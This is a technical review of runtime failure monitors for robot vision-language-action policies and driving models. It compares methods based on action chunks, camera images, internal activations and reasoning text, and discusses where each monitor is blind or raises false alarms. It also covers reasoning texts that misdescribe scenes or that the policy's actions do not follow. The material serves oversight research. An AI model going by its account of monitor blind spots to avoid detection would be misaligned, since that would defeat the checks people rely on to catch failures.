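*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by researchers at NASA, combines two tools for the same taxiing task and reports initial results. During development, SYSAI learns statistical models of how the aircraft and its network behave under different conditions. It passes this information to R2U2, a monitor that runs on board. *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes how this monitor checks rules in temporal logic while the aircraft operates.

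The combined system's rules can also include probabilities. For example, a rule could require the aircraft to slow down if, for two seconds, the network's estimates have been improbable given the current light. To support certification, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends SYSAI to help developers meet the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's objectives for systems that use machine learning.

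## Watching a learned policy from outside: its actions and the camera images

A monitor on a taxiing aircraft can measure the distance to the centreline directly, but no instrument measures how well a grasp is going. The warehouse robot's monitor can instead look for signs of failure in the VLA's action chunks, the camera images and the instruction. It can receive all three even if a supplier delivers the VLA as a closed program.

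### When successive chunks disagree

A policy often computes a new chunk before the robot reaches the end of the old one, so both chunks contain commands for some of the same moments. If the policy is keeping to its plan, these commands should roughly match. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure how far they differ. Suppose a chunk holds *H* actions, each action consists of *D* numbers, and the policy recomputes after *s* actions. Two consecutive chunks then overlap for *H* − *s* actions, and the mismatch is

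*E* = (sum of the squared differences in the overlap) / ((*H* − *s*) × *D*).

In this invented example, each action is a single number, the gripper's sideways movement in centimetres. Chunks hold five actions, and the policy recomputes after two:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chunk | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Second chunk, if the plan holds | | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
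| Second chunk, if the arm turns back | | | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

If the plan holds, the differences at moments 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so *E* is 0.02/3, or about 0.007. If the arm turns back, the differences are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, and *E* is about 1.55.

ActProbe also uses the magnitude of each chunk, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, to catch oversized corrections that often precede a failure. Here the magnitude is 1.14 if the plan holds and 1.10 if the arm turns back, so it doesn't reveal the reversal.

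On Oishi and Ito's forklift, the controller executes commands from the old chunk while the network computes the new one, and the two chunks overlap only in those commands. By the time a monitor could compare the chunks, the forklift would already have carried out the overlapping commands, so the monitor could only hold back the next ones.

Some policies, such as OpenVLA, output one action at a time, so their outputs don't overlap. For these policies, ActProbe compares each action with the previous one, although the two can also differ because the arm is speeding up or slowing down normally.

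### Several valid ways to reach the box

Many policies sample from several workable options, so disagreement doesn't always mean trouble. For example, if a post stands in front of the blue box, the VLA might go round it on the left or the right equally often.

STAC (Statistical measures of Temporal Action Consistency), which Agia and colleagues published in 2024, therefore compares distributions of chunks. At each decision, the monitor draws many chunks from the policy for the same input. It then measures the distance between these samples and those from the previous decision, using only the moments they share. The distance that Huang and colleagues attribute to STAC is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

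*M* = (average similarity among the earlier samples) + (average similarity among the later samples) − 2 × (average similarity between earlier and later samples).

If the similarity is 1 for two chunks that pass the post on the same side and 0 otherwise, *M* takes these values:

| Earlier samples | Later samples | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
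| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

In the first row the policy is undecided, which causes no alarm. In the second row it settles on one side, which gives a moderate value, and in the third it reverses its plan. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the engineer needs only a small set of successful runs, and no failed ones, to calibrate the monitor.

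Drawing the samples is slow. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a STAC check with 32 chunks per decision took 224 milliseconds, including the policy's own computation, compared with 67 milliseconds for the policy alone. On a forklift that starts a new inference every 200 milliseconds, such a check would finish after the next chunk was due. The monitor also needs access to call the policy repeatedly with the same input, which subscribing to the chunk topic doesn't provide.

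STAC also raised many false alarms in these tests. With the policy π0 on simulated tabletop tasks, it caught 94% of the failed runs but raised an alarm on about 78% of the successful ones. The second figure is inferred from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm.

FIPER, published by Römer and colleagues in 2025, combines uncertainty over the sampled actions with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images are. For the images, it uses random network distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, random network on familiar images. The small network's error is high on unfamiliar images, so FIPER uses that error to measure unfamiliarity.

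On the same π0 runs, FIPER caught 85% of the failures, with false alarms on about 12% of the successes. But it takes as much time as STAC, and its alarms came late, on average 18% of the run's length after the failure began. An unfamiliar image also doesn't always mean failure, because the robot may handle a new box well.

### Predicting failure from the actions alone

ActProbe needs no extra samples because it uses the chunks the policy already produces. A network of about 24,000 parameters receives the mismatch, the magnitude and the elapsed time for each chunk, and keeps a memory of earlier chunks. At the start of the run, it also receives a numerical summary of the instruction, because a movement that is normal in one task may be alarming in another. The network outputs a probability of failure for every chunk and adds about 3 milliseconds.

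Huang and colleagues trained it on 50 runs per task, each labelled only as a success or a failure. They tested it on four policies in two simulated benchmarks, with tasks such as moving objects, opening drawers and switching on appliances. Their main measure is the AUROC calculated from the first quarter of each run. The AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one (0.5 is chance).

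ActProbe's strongest competitor overall was a version of SAFE, a monitor that reads the policy's activations. In the four settings with both familiar and new tasks, SAFE averaged 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.65 on new ones, while ActProbe averaged 0.76 and 0.74. Huang and colleagues argue that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small network trained on them learns details of the training tasks that don't apply to new ones. They also object that suppliers of closed models don't give access to activations.

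Results from a simpler monitor in the same tests support this argument. The monitor measures only the disagreement between overlapping chunks and needs no training on failures, yet it beat SAFE on new tasks in two of the three settings where it applies.

The evidence that overlaps work better than repeated sampling is weaker. With the same type of small network, overlaps gave an AUROC of 0.705 on new tasks, and repeated samples gave 0.682. In that comparison, ActProbe scored 0.721 and FIPER 0.710. Elsewhere in the paper, ActProbe scores 0.738 with the same policy and tasks, so its lead over FIPER is smaller than the difference between its two scores.

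Run length may also have helped ActProbe, which takes elapsed time as an input. A failed run that continues until the time limit has a longer first quarter than a quick success. A fairer test would cut off all runs after the same amount of time.

ActProbe also depends on a correct description of the task. When Huang and colleagues gave it an instruction from a different category, its AUROC on coffee-making tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. With no instruction, its AUROC was 0.63.

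The monitors performed poorly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues took a policy and monitors trained in simulation and transferred them to a humanoid. The policy tried to pick up a pear 12 times and a milk carton 12 times, and they then ran the monitors on the recordings. ActProbe classified 11 of the 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for the simple overlap monitor. However, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct for at least 12 attempts. ActProbe might do better after calibration on the real robot, because its threshold came entirely from simulated runs.

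### Asking whether the robot is making progress

A stalled robot can still produce consistent action chunks, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* pairs STAC with a vision-language model in a system called Sentinel. The model receives video of the run and a description of the task, and answers questions about the robot's progress. It needs no training on the task, and it can be slower than STAC because a stalled robot is less urgent than an arm about to hit something.

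Together, the two monitors detected over 97% of the failures of several policies, in simulation and on real robots, on tasks such as closing a box and tucking in a chair. This figure includes failures detected only at the last moment, and it doesn't account for false alarms.

The video half of Sentinel relies on the model's ability to notice when progress stops or reverses. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 27 evaluators. Most were reward models, which score how well a robot's behaviour fulfils a task and are often used to train policies. The rest were mainly general-purpose vision-language models. The 1,117 test videos show real robots attempting 52 tasks, with labels marking every moment when the task advanced or was set back.

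The reward model RoboReward was good at judging finished runs. The top 10% of runs in its ranking contained about twice as many fully completed runs as a random selection would. But it was the weakest of the specialised evaluators at detecting setbacks. When the task's state got worse from one second to the next, RoboReward lowered its score only 4.4% of the time. Its 1-to-5 scale is too coarse to register most changes.

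The other evaluators weren't reliable either. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf after 19.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators. Five lowered their scores, while two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

A robot's progress on a task usually increases with time, so an evaluator that scores progress from video can look accurate by tracking elapsed time. A common test measures how closely the scores follow elapsed time in successful runs. A control that ignored the video and reported only the time got a perfect result on this test. When time and progress diverged, nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed time more closely than progress in most runs.

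How an engineer queries the model also affects its accuracy. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time, it caught 36% of the setbacks, and 33% of its reports were correct. When it received the whole sequence of images, it caught 24% of the setbacks, and 74% of its reports were correct. These figures are for changes within one second, so a monitor could still catch a failed run by detecting one of several setbacks. To catch a stalled robot, it would need to detect that the score has stopped rising.

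### Judging an action before the robot carries it out

Monitors that judge only the current images can't raise an alarm until something looks wrong. If a box stands safely near the edge of a shelf and the next action chunk would push it off, the current image shows no problem. A monitor that checks the image and the chunk together could detect the danger before the box falls.

ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues that predicts the outcome of proposed actions, has two parts:

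1. A detector condenses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and computes a risk score from it. It learns from successful and failed runs. The target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
2. A predictor takes this list and up to ten actions of the proposed chunk, and predicts what the list will be after the robot has carried them out. The detector's final stage then scores the predicted list.
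3. ReAP raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

The rising target leads to earlier warnings. When Liu and colleagues instead labelled every image of a failed run as a failure, the detector's average alarm time went from 45% of the way through the run to 95%, counting missed failures as 100%.

In simulation, ReAP had the best combined score for accuracy and early warning with all four policies tested. The following results are for OpenVLA, which failed in 75 of the 150 test runs. The false alarm rate, the share of successful runs with an alarm, is again calculated from the published balanced accuracy:

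| Monitor | Signal | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Average alarm, relative to start of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Images and proposed actions | 81% | 27% | 8% of the run before |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images and sampled actions | 68% | 7% | 49% of the run after |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar images | 67% | 24% | 14% of the run after |
| SAFE | Activations | 49% | 12% | 5% of the run after |

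ReAP warns early and catches the most failures, but it would interrupt more than a quarter of the successful runs. With π0 it raised fewer false alarms, at a rate of about 5%, and caught 78% of the failures. The times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began, and the averages leave out missed failures. FIPER's result is for an adapted version, because OpenVLA normally chooses its actions without randomness.

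The predictor does use the actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed actions with ones from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Predicting further ahead helped little. With π0, balanced accuracy was 0.83 whether the predictor worked one step ahead or ten. The detector alone reached 0.84 and both parts together 0.87, so part of ReAP's advantage comes from having two chances to detect a failure.

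ReAP's detector takes about 10 milliseconds and doesn't have to wait for the policy, while its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's computation time. Robometer, a reward model that estimates progress from video, was almost as accurate as the detector after training on the same runs, but it took 109 milliseconds.

On a real two-armed robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, in 40 test runs per task. Each task had its own monitor, trained on between 40 and 200 runs. The alarms didn't stop the robot, so the tests didn't measure how many failures a fallback would have prevented.

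Balanced accuracy fell to 0.68 on three simulated tasks left out of the training, even though Liu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. Random network distillation, which does not train on failures, reached 0.66. ReAP transferred better between policies, scoring 0.82 on π0's runs after training on OpenVLA's, compared with 0.87 after training on π0's own.

### A smooth reach for the wrong box

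If the VLA has learned to reach for the left-hand box instead of the blue one, it may do so steadily and at normal speed. STAC and ActProbe then have nothing to detect. ActProbe receives the instruction but not the images, so it can't determine which box is blue.

ReAP's detector and predictor receive images and actions but no instruction. Picking up a white box, for example, is correct only if the customer ordered it. If the images and actions are the same whether or not the customer ordered the box, ReAP must produce the same output in both cases.

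Giving a vision-language model both the instruction and the video isn't enough for reliable detection. Liang and colleagues found that general-purpose models noticed dropped objects far more often than objects put in the wrong place. After a wrong placement, the models reported a setback barely more often than at any other time. Some specialised evaluators did better, but none caught more than half of these errors. An engineer could catch a wrong box by adding a separate check that compares the label on the box in the gripper with the order.

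### Contact that the camera can't see

As the gripper closes, its fingers may hide the box from the camera, so a monitor can't detect whether the grip is firm. More than a third of the single-camera views in Liang and colleagues' videos showed too little to judge the task fully, and such views made nearly every evaluator less accurate. None could flag insufficient evidence, and most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress when a view showed nothing of the task.

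Additional camera views can help evaluators. Five evaluators with a separate input for each camera did better with two additional views and an obstructed main view than with a clear main view alone. However, their judgment depended on which camera was the main one, and an evaluator that received all the views tiled into a single image didn't improve.

A monitor can also judge the grasp before the fingers hide it. ContactGuard, which Liu and colleagues compare with their own monitor, starts checking when the gripper is about to close. It predicts the situation 30 steps ahead and uses this prediction to estimate whether the grasp will fail, which takes about 19 milliseconds. Training ContactGuard requires recordings of grasps labelled as successes or failures.

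## Watching a learned policy from inside: its activations

A monitor outside the VLA has to wait for the finished action chunk. The network computes that chunk in many steps, and code running in the same process can copy the intermediate values, called activations, and pass them to a monitor.

### How a monitor gets the activations

A VLA divides its input into tokens, such as patches of the camera image and words of the instruction, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. If *z*ᵢ is a vector entering layer *i*, the layer computes a change *f*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) and passes on

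*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ).

An engineer chooses a layer and adds a few lines of code that copy its activations at every inference. The network computes these activations anyway, so the monitor adds little computation beyond its own. The monitor often uses a probe, a small model trained to estimate one quantity from the activations (unrelated to the probe effect). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

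Activations can reveal a decision before the policy outputs it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies π0.5, a VLA in which a large vision-language network feeds a smaller network that computes the actions. On a real arm, linear probes on the first network's activations predicted the next action with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, before the second network had started.

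This head start is short. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 took 77 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a fast graphics processor, so a monitor that reads the chunk gets the same information less than a tenth of a second later. A monitor that reads activations would gain more time only if they changed before the robot made its mistake. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor typically raised its alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure had begun.

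### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) recorded the activations of the policy π0-FAST in ten simulated tasks and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Whatever the task, the points from failed runs drifted into the same region, which those from successful runs stayed out of. In one run, the points entered this region when the arm dropped a pot. Such maps distort distances, so this pattern is a reason to try a monitor but not evidence that one works.

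SAFE reads the last layer's activations. In its simpler version, a small network turns them into a number between 0 and 1 at each inference, and the monitor adds these numbers into a running score. If the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8. SAFE raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold derived from successful runs. A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

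To train SAFE, Gu and colleagues needed only a success-or-failure label for each run. They tested it on four combinations of policy and simulator. The simpler version's AUROC averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. Most of this performance doesn't require a trained network, because comparing each activation vector with the nearest ones from earlier runs gave 0.81 and 0.74.

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the arm reached and grasped correctly and only then dropped the box. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same labels but let the training find the moment of failure. Their monitor reads the activations from which the policy computes its actions. It averages them over short windows of time, and an LSTM gives each window a score between 0 and 1. Two rules shape these scores during training:

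- The highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin.
- The window with the sharpest rise counts as the start of the failure. The average score from there on has to exceed the average before it by a second margin.

Suppose a failed run has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The score rises most sharply at the fourth window. The average is 0.13 before that window and 0.80 from it onward, so the difference of 0.67 satisfies a margin of 0.5. If the highest score in a successful run is 0.3, the first rule's difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This is less than a margin of 1.0, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

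The second rule can't find failures on its own, because the sharpest rise in a score is useful only if the score already tracks failure. With that rule alone, balanced accuracy was 0.58 for OpenVLA and 0.60 for π0, where 0.5 is chance. The first rule alone reached 0.83 and 0.86, and the two together reached 0.84 and 0.89. When Park and colleagues instead gave every moment the label of its run, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

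On new simulated tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for the simpler SAFE. With π0.5 on a harder benchmark, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.71 and SAFE 0.64. On a real arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.91 on new tasks with cubes and 0.97 on new kitchen tasks. It takes about 1 millisecond per step. The accuracy figures are averages over thresholds that allow false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, which would stop a busy warehouse robot many times a day.

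### Reading progress from successful runs

Failed runs are expensive to collect on a real robot and can damage it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, therefore train a linear probe only on successful demonstrations. For each moment *t* of a demonstration of length *T*, the probe learns to output the share of the run that remains, 1 − *t*/*T*. If successful runs last *L* steps on average, the monitor's score is

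*s* = (probe's output) − (1 − *t*/*L*).

Suppose successful picks last 100 steps on average. At step 60, 0.40 of the pick should remain. If the arm is still missing the box and the probe outputs 0.75, the score is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A run that is ahead of schedule has a negative score and causes no alarm.

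Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, so the probe has only about 2,000 weights. They trained it on 300 successful runs of π0.5 in six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 other runs, half of them failures. SAFE received 300 failed runs as additional training data. The comparison also included FAIL-Detect, which learns what activations normally look like in successful runs, and the video-based reward model Robometer. The failures caught are those detected by the end of the run with thresholds that give a 5% false alarm rate:

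| Monitor | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, new tasks | Failures caught | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 64% | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.930 | 0.896 | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 0.923 | 0.859 | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.634 | not reported | 0.17 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | not tested | 72% | 550 ms |

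The probe's performance barely drops on new tasks, but SAFE makes good use of the failed runs and catches more failures. Halfway through the runs, the probe had caught only 19% of the failures.

Elapsed time may account for part of the probe's result. In the example, the expected share falls below zero after step 100, so at step 120 the score is 0.2 even if the probe outputs 0, meaning the task is finished. A failed run that lasts until the time limit can therefore cause an alarm whatever its activations contain. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report how well elapsed time alone would have done.

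In 120 runs on a real arm, 20 for each of six tasks, they also tested whether the score separated moments before a failure from moments after it. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.92 on five tasks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, where a few spilled beans hardly change the image. The published averages are 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but averaging the six task values gives 0.72 and 0.76, so the probe's lead on familiar tasks is doubtful. Its lead on new tasks was clearer, at 0.81 to 0.69.

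### Measuring the distance from the training data

VLA-FAIL doesn't need failed runs either. It checks how unusual the current activations are compared with those the policy produces on its training data. For this it uses the Mahalanobis distance *D*, whose square is

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

Here *x* is the current activation vector and μ the average vector over the training data. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

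Suppose a vector has only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

*D*² = (*x*₁² − 1.6 *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / 0.36.

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But *D*² is about 1.1 for the first point and 10 for the second, because in the training data one number was rarely high when the other was low. A monitor that checked each number separately would miss this difference.

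In π0.5, the last layer produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 20 actions in a chunk. Seligmann and colleagues compute a separate μ and Σ for each of the 20 positions and use the largest *D*² as the score. π0.5 starts every chunk from random noise, which also affects the activations, so the monitor reads them from an extra pass that always starts from the same noise.

The other half of VLA-FAIL compares overlapping chunks, much as ActProbe does. It divides the mismatch by the speed of the movement, because a one-centimetre deviation matters more when the arm is moving slowly and precisely. It also smooths the result so that a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either half exceeds its threshold.

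The robot tests covered π0.5 and a smaller policy, X-VLA, on six tasks such as stacking blocks and tidying a toy kitchen, with 62 to 235 runs per policy and task. Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve rather than the AUROC. It is 1.0 for a perfect monitor and equals the share of failed runs for a random one. With π0.5, the distance alone averaged 0.72 over the six tasks, the chunk comparison alone 0.83, and the two combined 0.77. With X-VLA, the distance scored 0.91, while the chunk comparison and the combination both scored about 0.94.

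On average, reading the activations didn't make detection more accurate than comparing the chunks, which any subscriber can do. But it was faster, because the distance needs no smoothing and often rose earlier. It also caught some failures in which the arm kept retrying the same movement.

The thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to 5%, but they were set using only 20 successful runs. With π0.5, the actual false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 33% across five tasks, and VLA-FAIL caught between 33% and 89% of the failures. These ranges exclude the sixth task, stacking cups, for which the paper prints identical figures for both policies. VLA-FAIL added 1 millisecond to π0.5's computing time and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 milliseconds.

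### Alarms that name a cause

A high distance doesn't tell an engineer what went wrong. Ahmed and colleagues try to explain the alarm as well. Single activations are hard to interpret, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers and spreads each quantity over many of them. The remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of directions *u*:

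*x* ≈ *b* + α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₘ*u*ₘ.

Its training penalises both the error of this approximation and the sum of the α values, so almost all the α values end up at zero. Each direction is called a feature. Of the 8,192 features for π0.5's first network on the real robot, only 30 to 40 are active in a typical vector.

Ahmed and colleagues next compare the features with a fixed list of facts, such as "the gripper closes next" or "the bowl is grasped". They name a feature after a fact if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the fact is true. They then repeat this test on runs they did not use to choose the names.

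The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how long it has been active and how often it switches on and off. It combines these values in a weighted sum, so an engineer can calculate how much each one contributed to an alarm. For example, the camera may show that the gripper closed short of a bowl, but not why. If "the gripper closes next" was active while "the gripper is near the bowl" was not, the monitor attributes the failure to a decision to close too early rather than a wrong estimate of the bowl's position.

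In simulated tests with π0.5 on 77 failed and 88 successful runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991. It caught 99% of the failures, with false alarms on 3% of the successes. A monitor using the original activations reached 0.988, so the names didn't reduce accuracy. With OpenVLA, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on three groups of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how much computing time the monitor needs.

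The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the features' activity into a short note, but the note named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs. A simple rule applied to the same data did about as well. The list of facts didn't cover enough phases of the tasks to tell similar failures apart.

A feature can also predict the action it is named for without causing it. To test for causation, Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while the policy ran. With OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. With π0.5, doing the same with a feature named for one direction made the arm move the opposite way.

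### Nineteen attempts at a stove

On a real arm, π0.5 failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best version of the named-feature monitor had an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes.

Eleven failures and eight successes form 88 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.84 means that the monitor scored the failure higher than the success in about 74 of them. A single success with a higher score than every failure would put 11 pairs in the wrong order and lower the AUROC by 0.125. The 0.84 also comes from the best of several versions of the monitor. The main version reached 0.70, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.95, so it may be no better than chance. In 22 attempts at stacking cups, the main version reached 0.60 and the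 best one 0.70.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to short recordings, which ended when the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. When they trained and tested the monitor on equally few OpenVLA runs from the simulator, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. This makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't narrow the interval for the real robot.

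### Closed networks and new versions

All these monitors need values that a supplier may keep inside a closed program. The supplier could publish these values without releasing the network. For one chunk of π0.5, the vectors that VLA-FAIL reads contain 20 × 1,024 numbers, or about 82 kilobytes at four bytes each, which is less than the roughly 150 kilobytes of a single 224 by 224 pixel camera image. The customer would also need μ and Σ, which only someone with the training data can compute.

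Another option is to probe a public model that receives the same images. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a progress probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is based on. This probe detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5 in the same test. The customer would then not need access to the policy, but would have to run a second network with three billion parameters.

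A probe's weights fit only the network it was trained on. After an update, the same position in the activation vector may represent something else, so a new version of the warehouse robot's VLA needs a new monitor. For VLA-FAIL, building the monitor took about an hour of computing per task. For a progress probe, engineers can run old recordings of successful demonstrations through the new version to get the activations they need. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek need examples of failure, and the new version may fail in different ways from the old one.

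### The scene or the behaviour

Huang and colleagues object that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour. This applies most to monitors that measure distance, because any unfamiliar box changes the activations. In Park and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, a Mahalanobis monitor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on new ones, and FAIL-Detect showed a similar drop. The progress probe and SAFE lost much less in the same comparison, although SAFE lost more in Huang and colleagues' tests. The Mahalanobis monitor was simpler than VLA-FAIL, which Seligmann and colleagues tested under changed conditions but only on tasks for which they had trained the policy.

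As a control, Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes on an untrained copy of π0.5. Using the vision-language network's activations, the probes still predicted the facts of the stove task with a median AUROC of 0.87, because the image and joint angles reach its layers even without training. In the network that computes the actions, the AUROC was 0.51. Monitors of this action network did worse on the real robot, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the stove task and 0.29 on the cups, although the control suggests monitoring it to avoid the scene's influence.

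If the warehouse robot's VLA has learned to reach for the left-hand box, its activations during a wrong pick may look just like those from its training. A progress probe would also show normal progress. Seligmann and colleagues list ignored instructions among the failures that VLA-FAIL can miss. An engineer could train a probe to read which box the policy is reaching for and compare that with the box it was told to pick. The probe's training runs would need to include blue boxes on both sides, or the probe could learn the same shortcut.

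## Reasoning text as a signal for a monitor

A monitor could more easily tell which box the warehouse robot's VLA is reaching for if the VLA named the box in text. Some VLAs generate a short text before they act, such as "The blue box is on the right. Now pick up the blue box." A monitor could compare this text with the customer's order before the arm moves. The comparison is useful only if the text matches the scene and the arm then does what the text describes. An engineer could also correct the robot by editing the text, but only if the text causes the action.

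### How a policy learns to write before it acts

Zawalski and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as embodied chain-of-thought. They trained a VLA to generate a plan, subtasks and visual details such as the positions of objects and of the gripper before each action, as *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) explains. If *o* is the observation, *z* the text and *a* the action chunk, the policy works in two stages:

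π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) × π(*a* | *z*, *o*).

The last factor contains both *z* and *o*, so the network can base the action on the text or use only the images.

Most robot demonstrations come with a single instruction for the whole task, so someone has to add the reasoning texts. For *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini divide recordings of simulated tasks into steps and write a one-sentence plan for each step. They then checked the results by hand. They trained the policy π0 to predict both the texts and the actions that follow them, giving the two kinds of error equal weight. The trained policy outputs one marker before a text and another before actions. Each text lists the whole plan, the completed steps and the next step.

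DeepThinkVLA generates a new text before every chunk of ten actions. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that training it only to imitate example texts was not enough. When they changed how the robot's actions played out, its success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points, compared with 31.6 for a policy without texts. They therefore added a second training stage that rewards the policy when its text and actions together complete the task.

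Developers also promote the texts as a way to make robots transparent. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the papers that introduced such policies argue that people can inspect the plan and correct it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of driving VLAs likewise present the text as an explanation of the car's decisions. When Zawalski and colleagues tested correction by rewriting the text using human feedback, success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. This result supports the claim that people can steer a robot by editing its text, but the text may still describe the robot's unedited behaviour badly.

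### Does the text match the scene?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 reasoning texts from Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's open driving VLA, together with the planned paths. They called a text reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning was coherent. Fifty texts failed, and 43 of those contained a claim that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The sample favours variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

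The reasoning texts change with the camera images. Manalu and colleagues took 425 cases in which a driving VLA had named an important object, and edited that object out of the images. None of the texts generated from the edited images treated the missing object as present.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee et al., 2026) introduces TRUST, a monitor that checks a policy's reasoning text while the policy is still generating it. A second network receives the same images as the policy and the words generated so far, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. It needs no access to the policy's weights or activations. To train it, Karnik and colleagues collected several texts for each scene, kept the scenes where the texts contradicted one another, and had a vision-language model label each text.

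TRUST matched the labels on 88.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts, compared with 75.9% for a monitor that approved everything. It caught 86% of the incorrect texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. When a different model labeled 100 of the scenes, TRUST caught 71% of the texts labeled incorrect, so part of its measured accuracy comes from matching the original labeling model's standards.

### Does the action match the text?

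Wu and colleagues found that the text was often the more reliable part. On familiar tasks, a policy trained on their smallest set of demonstrations always produced a correct plan, and most failures came from the actions. In one example the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper closed on the cream cheese. They call this mismatch the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. Their method, SEAL, tries to close it whenever the policy generates a new plan:

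1. The policy generates ten action sequences for the same plan. Each runs until the policy would write its next text.
2. Copies of the simulator carry out the sequences and produce images of the results.
3. A vision-language model compares the plan with the first image of the run and the predicted final image, and judges whether the sequence fulfils the plan.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

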